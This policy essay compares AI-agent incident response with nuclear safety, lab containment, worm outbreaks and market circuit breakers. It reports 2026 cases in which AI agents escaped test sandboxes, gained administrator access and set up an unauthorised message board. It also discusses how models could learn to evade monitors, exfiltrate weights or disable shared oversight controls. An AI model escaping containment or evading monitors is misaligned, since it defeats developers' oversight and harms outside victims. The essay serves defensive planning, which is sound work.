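The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, already gives developers a secure way to share information. According to slides from NIST's May workshop, the sharing covers weaknesses in models, threats from people who want to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons. An agent that starts an unauthorised message board doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. It could count as a weakness, but the slides' examples are things people do to a model, namely using tricks to defeat its safeguards and planting harmful material in its training data. The Forum should add a category for what models do unprompted.

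The slides also sensibly warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, because a company's lawyers would then advise it to share nothing. However, the slides describe no inspections or ratings, so the Forum resembles INPO in exchanging lessons but lacks the pressure to act on them.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend mainly on published accounts, so a near miss on a developer's own machines appears there only if someone discloses it. Such a database would have been little use to TWA's pilots, who needed to hear about the United crew's mistake before it became news.

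### Who could promise not to punish?

An AI version of the pilots' system would need to send reports to a body that understands the technology and can't penalise anyone. NIST comes closest among US agencies, since it writes standards but doesn't enforce them. The October practices already list NIST as a recipient of reports, along with the NSA, an intelligence agency that some engineers may be less willing to confide in.

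The promise of leniency is harder to copy. The FAA can credibly offer it to pilots because it is the body they fear most. An AI developer has to worry about several states, the European Union and anyone with grounds to sue. No federal agency can waive a fine in California or stop a private lawsuit, so the protection would have to come from Congress.

Removing names from reports would not hide much either. A report about a confusing chart could come from almost any of the hundreds of thousands of people who work in American aviation. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and an expert could often guess the company from a description of the test. The employee who wrote the report might still stay anonymous in a company of thousands, which would help because the people who see a near miss first are often engineers with no say over what the company discloses. With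 a confidential channel, an employee could have reported the message board outside OpenAI in May, if someone had understood what it meant.

NASA also destroys the original reports, which leaves nothing for a court to demand. If a developer destroyed its logs, a proper investigation would be impossible. Legislators could instead bar the use of the report in court and leave the logs and other evidence available. A victim could still sue, and the developer would be no worse off for having written an honest account.

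Ortega notes that a reporting regime may also need to accept reports from consumers and from companies that build on a model. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did, which suggests that outsiders see things a developer misses.

### Can rivals police one another?

Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath argues in Live Science that the big AI companies are now hostages of one another and should inspect each other's models before release, with the state ready to enforce the rules. Elon Musk has suggested peer review, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Bhardwaj admits that such schemes can turn into a cartel or a public relations exercise, and says they work only within a system of public authority.

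Competition law could treat some safety cooperation between AI companies as a cartel. Companies can probably tell each other how a sandbox failed without much legal risk. An agreement to hold back a model until rivals have approved it is riskier because it limits what customers can buy. A safety motive may not protect it in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the society's argument that competition would endanger the public. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Rivals would probably need another exception before they could agree to delay one another's models without serious legal risk.

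The utilities also had little to lose by being candid. Most had a local monopoly in 1979, so a utility in Ohio could share its best methods with one in Pennsylvania without losing customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, who can switch within days. An inspector from a rival developer would see training methods that could be very valuable to their employer, and might be tempted to find fault with a model that was about to outperform their employer's. Independent inspectors paid by all the companies would reduce both problems, though they would know less about the latest systems than the people who build them.

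AI developers are also less exposed to each other's failures than nuclear operators are. A disaster at one developer could bring harsh rules for all, but a smaller failure may just send its customers to a competitor. AI has no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which makes nuclear operators help pay for one another's accidents. If governments want developers to inspect each other seriously, a shared fund for victims of large accidents might do more than any pledge, because it would give each company a financial stake in its rivals' safety.

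INPO now struggles to attract new companies in the nuclear industry. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. A former NRC official told him that start-ups, which have not seen the benefits, are more likely to regard INPO as red tape. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections of existing plants, and its chair justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed among companies that had all lived through the Three Mile Island accident. A club of today's leading AI developers would have the same difficulty attracting each new company that learned to train a powerful model. If a government had cut its own oversight because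 of the club, it would have little control over companies that did not join.

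## Containment built in advance, and what shutdown does not solve

An industry that shared every lesson would still have accidents, so nuclear engineers assume that equipment will break and operators will make mistakes. They place several protections one behind another, which is called defence in depth. The five levels below come from the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), and the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five.

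| Level | Aim | Example at a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, good construction |
| 2 | Catch faults early | Instruments and controls that keep the reactor within its limits |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers foresaw | Emergency shutdown, backup cooling |
| 4 | Limit an accident worse than the design allowed for | Procedures for a damaged core, keeping the containment building intact |
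| 5 | Protect people after a release | Evacuation, sheltering |

The levels protect a series of physical barriers. Radioactive material sits inside solid fuel pellets, the pellets inside metal tubes, the tubes inside a sealed cooling system, and the cooling system inside a containment building. At Three Mile Island the containment building held, which is the main reason so little radioactivity escaped from the damaged core.

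Level 5 depends on planning zones. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants* describes two zones around each American plant. The main danger is breathing contaminated air in the first, which extends about 10 miles, and consuming contaminated food and water in the second, which extends about 50 miles. If the core is melting or about to melt, the plan is normally to evacuate everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind. Others in the 10-mile zone will probably be advised to stay indoors. Federal regulations (eCFR) also require operators to estimate beforehand how long an evacuation would take.

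### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, so its diesel generators started, and everything worked as designed for most of an hour.

Shutdown stops a reactor's chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat as radioactive atoms in it decay. This decay heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown and falls to about 1 per cent after an hour. Reactor 2 at Fukushima produced roughly 2,400 megawatts of heat at full power, so an hour after shutdown it was still producing about 24 megawatts. That is enough to boil away more than 30 tonnes of water an hour, and workers had to keep replacing the water for days.

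Then a tsunami about 14 metres high reached a plant whose owner had prepared for one of about 6 metres. It wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away, and it flooded generators and electrical panels, many of them in basements. Two generators serving the worst-hit reactors stayed above the water and could still run, but the flood had ruined the panels that carried their electricity. Reactors 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, which left the operators without most of their instruments.

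Reactor 1 had another cooling system that needed no pumps. Its designers had made some of its valves close if the control circuits lost power, because a lost signal could mean a broken pipe, and closing the valves was the safe response to that. In a blackout the valves needed to stay open, but they closed when the flood cut the power, and the cooling largely stopped.

Three cores melted over the following days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, including that of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core. The hydrogen in reactor 4's building had apparently come from reactor 3 through shared ventilation pipes.

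The IAEA's advisers had warned of this danger fifteen years earlier, writing that a fire, flood or earthquake could start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Fukushima's nominally separate backups were on the same site and relied on the same assumption about how high the sea could rise.

The plans for protecting people outside the plant also covered too small an area. The US government urged Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, although the evacuation zone in the US has a radius of only 10 miles. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) argues that this difference suggests a disconnect in the rules. The NRC's *Emergency Planning Zones* presents the zones as a starting point for measures further out in an extremely unlikely event. That is reasonable up to a point, but it doesn't help much if nobody has estimated evacuation times for a town 40 miles away. The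 10-mile rule for large reactors was still in force in August 2026, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

Evacuation can also kill people. Radiation had killed nobody, but Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that at least 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that March from complications of being moved.

### How a shared cause defeats extra barriers

Suppose that a plant has three barriers, and that each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times:

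1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that once in every 1,000 emergencies, whatever caused the emergency also knocks out all three barriers, as the tsunami did. The chance of total failure becomes:

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001

That is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times worse. A fourth barrier of the same kind would hardly change the total, because the flood would disable it too, but halving the chance of the flood would halve the total.

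Tests of single barriers would probably miss the problem. In this example, each barrier's failure rate rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Detecting that increase by testing one barrier at a time would take tens of thousands of tests, and the tests would have to include floods. The numbers are invented, but shared causes tend to account for most of the remaining risk once individual barriers are fairly good.

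The IAEA therefore treats the independence of the levels as necessary for defence in depth. But the textbook chapter in GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* describes total independence as an objective that engineers can't always reach.

Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), two engineers at the French power company EDF, argue that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. They have a point, since the remedy was to make the barriers more independent. American utilities, for example, now keep spare pumps and generators at depots in Memphis and Phoenix, far from most of the plants that might need them. But this reasoning makes the approach hard to refute, because it counts as working when the barriers hold, and any joint failure can be blamed on barriers that weren't independent enough.

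### SARS in the laboratory

Several of the AI incidents of 2026 began in tests, where people deliberately work with a hazard to study it. Biological laboratories do the same, and some failed to contain SARS, the lung disease that killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Within ten months of the epidemic's end in July 2003, the virus had escaped from laboratories in three cities.

In August 2003, a postgraduate student in Singapore fell ill after working with West Nile virus. Investigators found that SARS virus had contaminated his samples and that the laboratory's safety practices were poor. That December, a senior scientist working at the highest level of biological containment in a Taipei military laboratory caught SARS after opening a sealed transport chamber to clean up leaked waste. Neither man infected anyone else.

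The Beijing escape was worse. Researchers at the national virology institute had treated SARS virus to make it harmless and then moved it from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one, but the treatment hadn't fully worked. Two people at the institute caught the disease separately in the spring of 2004. One of them, a student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Beijing had nine cases in all, bringing the total across the three cities to eleven. Officials recognised the outbreak about four weeks after the student fell ill, then stopped it with quarantine and contact tracing.

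Eleven cases are too few to estimate a rate of escape, and infections without symptoms may have gone unnoticed, but the causes are still instructive. In Singapore and Beijing, the staff didn't know they were handling live SARS virus, so they had no reason to use the strongest precautions. Anthropic's security tests went wrong in a similar way. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A stronger sandbox may not help if people wrongly believe they are using it.

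### Do more safeguards make a system safer?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that extra safeguards could make things worse. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows the last so quickly that there is no time to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its failures rarely cause deaths. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers know what to watch. A nuclear plant has both properties, and each added safety device gives it more parts that can interact.

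Perrow's examples include Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. Late in its construction, engineers fixed zirconium plates to the bottom of the reactor vessel because the government's safety advisers were worried about where melted fuel might collect. In October 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, partly melting the fuel in two assemblies. Nobody was hurt. It took more than a year to retrieve and identify the plate, partly because the plates weren't on the drawings.

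A larger case in computer security occurred in July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the opposite puzzle of how some organisations do dangerous work every day with very few accidents. They observed air traffic controllers, a nuclear plant and aircraft carriers, and found leaders who put safety ahead of output, people who checked one another's work, and constant training. Junior staff could also halt operations. Even a low-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

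The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that seemed to favour the optimists, since the United States had kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. In the archives he found a long series of near misses, some of them caused by safety measures. During the 1960s, for instance, the air force kept a bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or it had merely broken down. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had produced a nuclear explosion, headquarters could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, as it would have expected in a Soviet attack.

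Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents. None of Sagan's near misses ended in an accidental war, though with only one history to study, it is hard to tell how much of that was luck and how much was good practice. His cases do establish the narrower point that a new safeguard can create a new way for a system to fail, so whoever installs one should look for such failures first.

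AI agents fit Perrow's description in one respect, because nobody can list in advance how hundreds of them will interact. But developers can choose how tightly coupled a test is. If everything the agents have affected is on machines the developer controls, the developer can stop the test at any moment and lose only time and money, whereas a nuclear reactor keeps producing decay heat after it is shut down.

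### What the federal practices ask of developers

In 2026, agents escaped their test environments mainly by combining ordinary security weaknesses that people had overlooked. Much of what NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended that October is therefore meant to reduce the number of escape routes and limit what an agent can leave behind.

Agents should reach only the network addresses on a strict list, through a gateway that the developer monitors, and should run where possible on infrastructure that the developer discards after one use. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies single out channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. These channels deserve the attention because the developer can't simply switch off a copy running elsewhere.

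Before a test starts, the developer should assess the risks, and senior leaders should be satisfied that they are acceptable. One assessment can cover several runs, according to the National Law Review. That saves work, but conditions may change between runs without people realizing it, as happened in the laboratories. A quick check of the network connection before each run would catch some of these changes.

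If something goes wrong, automatic controls should stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. Developers should also have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, even if the agents appear to be behaving well. Similarly, the IAEA's advisers wrote that having several protections doesn't justify running a nuclear plant without one of them. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to delay its July tests until its monitoring of agents' reasoning covered those tests.

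Shutdown can conflict with the need for evidence. Wiping a machine is the quickest way to clean it, but it also removes the record of what happened. When OpenAI rebuilt a crashed service, for example, the rebuild erased the agents' message board. The agencies recommend time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs complete enough to reconstruct each agent's actions. But prompts and outputs can contain private information, and MeriTalk reports that participants at NIST's May workshop saw a tension between keeping such records and protecting the information in them.

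To restart, developers should rebuild from verified copies, then check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls work. They should also test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and record why they restarted and what risk they accepted. The replay is the best of these steps because it tests the repair against a real incident. But it tests only one route, and an agent facing the same controls might try another.

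A further recommendation is that recovery from an incident during training shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make such behaviour harder to detect later. This has no nuclear equivalent, because a model in training, unlike a pump under repair, may learn from whatever the developer does next. If the developer penalises only the misbehaviour that its monitors catch, the model could learn to avoid the monitors. The agencies are right to raise this risk, although nobody has yet shown how to be sure of avoiding it.

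Having several of these controls adds less protection if a single cause can disable them all. A developer might treat monitoring of the model, its software, the machine and the network as four separate barriers. But if one administrator account can switch off all four, an agent that obtains that account can disable them together, as the tsunami disabled several safeguards at once. Agents gained administrator access at OpenAI in July, so this is a realistic concern. The shutdown control and at least one set of logs should be on separate systems, under accounts that nothing in the test environment can reach.

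### Why isolating one machine may not contain an agent

When a computer is infected, the usual first step is to disconnect it. This may not be enough for an AI agent, according to a NIST workshop report covered by ExecutiveGov. Agents can use many tools and connected services, so isolating a single machine may not prevent further unauthorised activity. For example, an agent might have started a job on a cloud service or given another program access to an account. Both would continue after the agent's own machine was offline, much as a nuclear reactor keeps producing decay heat after it is shut down.

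Workshop participants wanted more work on containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. Responders would revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys through which it acts, so that it loses access to every service at once. This requires an up-to-date record of every agent and the credentials it holds. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential. If twenty agents share a key, responders can't cut off one without stopping the other nineteen. He also points out that the October practices don't include these credentials among the layers developers should monitor, and workshop participants raised much the same concern.

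Responders can revoke only the credentials they know about. If an agent has taken a stranger's key, only the stranger or the service that issued it can cancel it. Cloud companies, resellers and other suppliers may also hold the logs, or be the only ones able to fix the fault. The participants therefore wanted contracts to settle in advance who must provide evidence and who must give notice of an incident. These concerns come from a workshop, and nobody has tested the proposed remedies against a capable agent trying to get around them. NIST plans to revise its incident guidance but has set no deadline.

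By the Mitiga executive's count, about half of the disclosed incidents reached someone outside the companies, and he complains that the October practices weren't written for those victims. The agencies do ask developers to notify victims and share a timeline, but there is no equivalent of the nuclear planning zone. A developer could list in advance the outside services its agents would be most likely to reach if the sandbox failed, with an emergency contact at each. This would take little effort, though the list, like the 10-mile zone, might turn out to cover too little.

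Responders who can't see how far an agent has got may also shut down too much. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension".

### When switching off the infrastructure is the only option

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses to catastrophic losses of control into three classes, according to how far a shutdown might have to go. Class 0 responses stay within a single data centre. Class 1 responses shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. Class 2 responses shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply.

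He recommends different methods for accidents and for adversaries. If AI systems are reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, he would use circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, officials would escalate step by step and hold each measure until they had verified that the threat was gone.

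The distinction is sensible in theory, but to use it, responders would have to know what kind of incident they were facing. OpenAI's staff mistook the crash of 4 July for an ordinary outage. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell the difference. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their escalation criteria, which seems safer here too.

He also separates containment from neutralisation, which means removing the threat itself. A contained system may be dormant, or may have left copies that start again when the network returns. If officials lift the restrictions too early, they face the same threat again. Drawing on a RAND researcher, he suggests that neutralisation might involve using another AI to hunt for the system, but notes that the second AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. The surest method is to keep some of the restrictions in place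 indefinitely or replace the equipment, and he doubts that governments would do either unless the damage were already enormous.

Shutting down infrastructure would itself be a disaster. A network outage lasting days could break supply chains, and Gruetzemacher thinks a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. He therefore proposes that officials use a measure only when they expect the incident to do at least roughly as much damage as the measure would. This rule is useful, but nobody has reliable estimates of either amount of damage. He wants extremely high confidence in the threat before a Class 2 shutdown, and admits that officials may not be able to get it quickly.

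Even choosing a safe default is difficult. He says that a compromised circuit breaker should disconnect the system. That is clearly right for an agent in a test, but disconnecting one that helps to run a hospital or a power grid could cause harm, much as the closed valves did at reactor 1. Operators of such services would need a way to run them without the AI, and staff who still knew how.

Gruetzemacher's most practical proposals would make containment easier to use. Large power stations would keep a physical shutdown control that nobody can override through a network. Robots would stop working unless a system under human control renewed their authorisation. Governments would prepare food, medicine and backup power for a long outage, which would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. He argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country can survive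 it. He doesn't estimate what the preparations would cost or address how countries would coordinate, although copies of an AI system could be running in several of them at once.

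## Acting in time when the hazard spreads

Some hazards grow while responders are still deciding what to do. If a hazard doubles every T hours, waiting d hours multiplies it by

2^(d/T)

until it starts to run out of people to infect or machines to take over. The same rule appears in *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave of COVID-19: delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles the infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

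In early 2020, COVID-19 outbreaks in many countries doubled in size about every three days, so a week's delay made them about five times larger (2^(7/3)). *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) used deaths in England and Wales to estimate growth of 0.254 a day, which means doubling every 2.7 days and growing nearly sixfold in a week.

No one has measured how fast an AI agent can copy itself, since the July agents didn't copy themselves. The table's doubling time of six hours is an assumption for illustration. In that time, each copy would have to find suitable hardware, move the model's weights there and start running. The true doubling time could be much longer.

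| Hazard | Doubling time | Growth in an hour | Growth in a day | Growth in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, early 2020 | About 3 days | 1% | 26% | 5 times |
| AI agent copying itself | 6 hours (assumed) | 12% | 16 times | Runs out of hardware |
| Code Red worm, 2001 | 37 minutes | 3 times | Runs out of targets | – |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | Runs out of targets | – | – |

### Slammer

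The Slammer worm began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software just before 5.30 a.m. UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, a rate of more than a hundredfold per minute.

Their longer article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), explains why Slammer spread so fast. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and an infected machine could send copies to random addresses without waiting for replies, on average about 4,000 times a second. The team's best early data came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that recorded every packet sent to it. Because they knew how many addresses the network covered, they could scale its counts up to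 the whole internet.

If infections had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, one infected machine would have become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The worm took longer because its copies soon competed for the same network capacity. It still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the port (the numbered channel) that Slammer used. This relieved the congestion that had led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, but it came too late to protect the vulnerable computers. Defenders were also lucky that little essential traffic used that port. Moore and colleagues think that if Slammer had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

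The effective response was to install a fix that Microsoft had released six months earlier. For the worst AI cases, where regaining control would be impossible, Gruetzemacher similarly recommends investing now to limit what an AI system could attack.

### Locking down a week earlier

With COVID-19, governments had days to decide. England went into lockdown on 23 March 2020. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated the effect of locking down on a different date. Their model divided people in seven regions by age, treated care homes separately and followed patients through hospital. They fitted it to records of deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibodies in donated blood, then reran it with the lockdown date changed.

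| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Extending the lockdown by two weeks at the other end would have prevented only about 8,300 deaths by December.

Acting a week earlier or later changes the deaths by a factor of 1.9 in one direction and 2.7 in the other, well short of the factor of five the formula gives. The formula applies only while growth is steady. By 23 March the government had already told people with symptoms to isolate and others to work from home, so the epidemic was probably slowing.

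Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model and objected to how it handled those weeks. Knock and colleagues let the trend in transmission change only at twelve chosen dates, starting on 16 March and mostly matching government decisions. If people changed their behaviour at other times, the model could assign the effect to the wrong measure. Wood and Wit replaced the straight lines between those dates with a flexible curve and corrected some assumptions about the timing of the illness. In their version, each infected person was probably infecting fewer than one other person on average some days before the lockdown began. They see "no sound basis" for using the original model to estimate how many people would have died with a different lockdown date, though they don't claim that lockdowns had no effect.

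This is a serious objection to the death figures, but it weakens the case for speed much less. If milder measures made infections fall, taking them earlier would have saved lives too. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* models something close to this, with both voluntary distancing and the lockdown starting a week earlier. It estimates 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, with 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69. But these estimates rely on confirmed cases, at a time when few people outside hospital could get a test.

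The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and puts the resulting reduction in deaths at about 23,000. Elsewhere the inquiry wrote that modelling had "established" this reduction. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, a letter published by the UK's statistics regulator, the inquiry accepted that the word was too definitive. Its more useful finding may be that earlier advisory restrictions might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

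Timing matters less once a hazard has stopped growing. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of the island of Ireland, found that starting the second lockdown a week earlier would have made no clear difference to hospital admissions. People had been reducing their contacts before the lockdown began.

### When there is time for a meeting

During a two-hour meeting in March 2020, COVID-19 cases grew by about 2 per cent. The hypothetical AI agent would grow by 26 per cent in that time, and the Slammer worm would have finished spreading in the first few minutes.

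Planners can compare a hazard's doubling time with the time people need to notice it, confirm it, decide and act. If people need no more than one doubling time, the problem at most doubles before they act. If they need ten, it grows a thousandfold, and the only useful response is pre-authorised action, which starts as soon as its trigger occurs. Someone with the authority to approve that action must do so beforehand.

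By this measure, the response in July 2026 was very slow. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts about nine days between the agents' escape attempt and OpenAI's first evidence of it. At the assumed rate of one doubling every six hours, nine days is enough time for 36 doublings, although an agent that copied itself would have run out of hardware long before then.

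On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that by a common estimate reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. It destroyed no files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until many were too overloaded to use. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took the program apart and had fixes within about a day. Distributing the fixes was harder, because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and couldn't receive the emails explaining them.

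Within weeks of the Morris worm, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University called the Computer Emergency Response Team. The researchers who fought the worm had relied on knowing one another, but now anyone could telephone the centre for help at any hour. Many countries and companies have since set up similar teams. They are valuable when a hazard takes hours or days to spread, but Slammer spread too fast for anyone to stop it by calling for help.

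The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 was somewhere in between. The worm encrypted files for ransom and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in England, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain for about $11, and the worm largely stopped spreading because it was programmed to quit if the domain responded.

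Hutchins didn't know that registering the domain would stop WannaCry. He routinely registered such domains to track infections, and for a few minutes his team believed that doing so had set off the encryption. Machines that were already encrypted stayed encrypted, and later versions of WannaCry didn't check for the domain. Planners can't count on finding another such switch, but they can give responders a standard procedure to use without asking permission, as Hutchins had.

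### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have made their first response to a crash automatic. US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 per cent in one day in October 1987. The thresholds in use since 2013 are percentage falls in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close.

| Fall | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3.25 p.m. or later |
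| 13% | The same |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

An earlier version stopped trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow had fallen only about 7 per cent. Its thresholds were set in points, and years of rising prices had made them far too sensitive, so the exchanges switched to percentages. The new thresholds proved too high on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent, much of that within minutes, without reaching the 10 per cent needed for a halt. A separate device at the Chicago futures exchange helped by pausing trading in one contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

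The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020. A working group judged that it had worked as intended, but the group included the exchanges, which were assessing their own scheme. On three of those days the market closed below the level at which trading had stopped. This is only weak evidence against the halts, because their purpose is to give people time to think.

China had a much worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a pause at 5 per cent and a full stop at 7 per cent. Both halted trading on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, and regulators suspended the scheme after four trading days.

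Stock market circuit breakers work because a share index is a single public number that nobody disputes, and because a short pause does little harm and ends automatically. An AI developer could find triggers nearly as clear, such as an agent contacting an address outside its permitted list, or more copies running than staff started. Thresholds that require judgement, such as whether an agent is being deceptive, would be much harder to automate. The Chinese case also suggests keeping some thresholds secret, since an agent that knew of one might rush to finish before reaching it or stay just below it.

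A pause also gives investigators time. Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, according to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The guidebook recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, describing what to do with the system during the investigation. Guidance summarised by Inside Privacy also tells organisations to define the conditions under which they will disable an AI system's autonomy.

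### The update that crashed 8.5 million machines

Fast defensive action can itself cause a disaster, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did on 19 July 2024. The company sent its customers' computers new instructions for detecting a technique that attackers had recently begun to use, and an error in the instructions crashed Windows. CrowdStrike released such instructions quickly and to everyone at once, with less testing than it gave new versions of its software.

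CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, more than a hundred times as many as Slammer is known to have infected. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, which in some cases took days.

Releasing the update so quickly gained very little. Even if attacks using the new technique had been doubling every day, an hour's delay would have let them grow by only about 3 per cent. CrowdStrike could have sent the update to 1 per cent of its customers' machines, waited an hour and seen the crashes. The fault might then have disabled about 85,000 machines. The company has since begun releasing these updates in stages and lets customers delay them.

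Staged release isn't always possible. Waiting even an hour would have been useless against the Slammer worm. In such cases, defenders need to have tested the response beforehand and to know how to undo it. Blocking a port meets both conditions fairly well, since an administrator can remove the block in minutes, but an update that prevents a machine from starting is very hard to undo remotely.

### How many false alarms to accept

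Suppose an alarm goes off because an agent may have left its test environment, and staff need 12 hours to check. Stopping all tests costs the developer $1 million if the alarm is false. If the alarm is real, the agent has already done $2 million of damage, and the total doubles every six hours, so the damage will reach $8 million by the time staff are sure. Waiting therefore costs an extra $6 million if the alarm is real and saves $1 million if it is false.

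Let p be the chance that the alarm is real. Stopping at once is cheaper on average when

p × 6 > (1 − p) × 1

which is true whenever p is above 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The figures are invented, but changing them shows what matters most.

| Doubling time | Extra damage from waiting 12 hours | Stop at once if p exceeds (needless stop costs $1 million) | Stop at once if p exceeds (needless stop costs $100 million) |
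|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $0.24 million | 80% | 99.8% |
| 6 hours | $6 million | 14% | 94% |
| 3 hours | $30 million | 3% | 77% |

When a hazard spreads slowly, it is usually worth checking whether an alarm is real before acting. But if the hazard spreads fast and stopping would do little harm, a developer should act on weak evidence and expect to be wrong most of the time. For example, if each alarm had a 14 per cent chance of being real, about six in seven stops would be unnecessary.

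A low threshold for stopping tests is difficult to sustain. Mengesha points out that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. After the fifth needless stop in a month, someone will propose raising the threshold, even though the next alarm may be real. The best remedy is to make stops less disruptive. If a test saves its progress regularly and can resume where it left off, a false alarm loses only an hour or two of work. The mass vaccination of 1976 had no such remedy, because nobody could take back a dose.

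### Exchanging plans beforehand

A developer can set triggers for its own machines, but if an agent escapes them, cloud providers, victims and governments may also need to act. Mengesha observes that these organisations would have to hold crucial conversations for the first time during the crisis, or act without knowing how the others reason. To address this, he proposes a Scenario Response Registry kept by a public authority.

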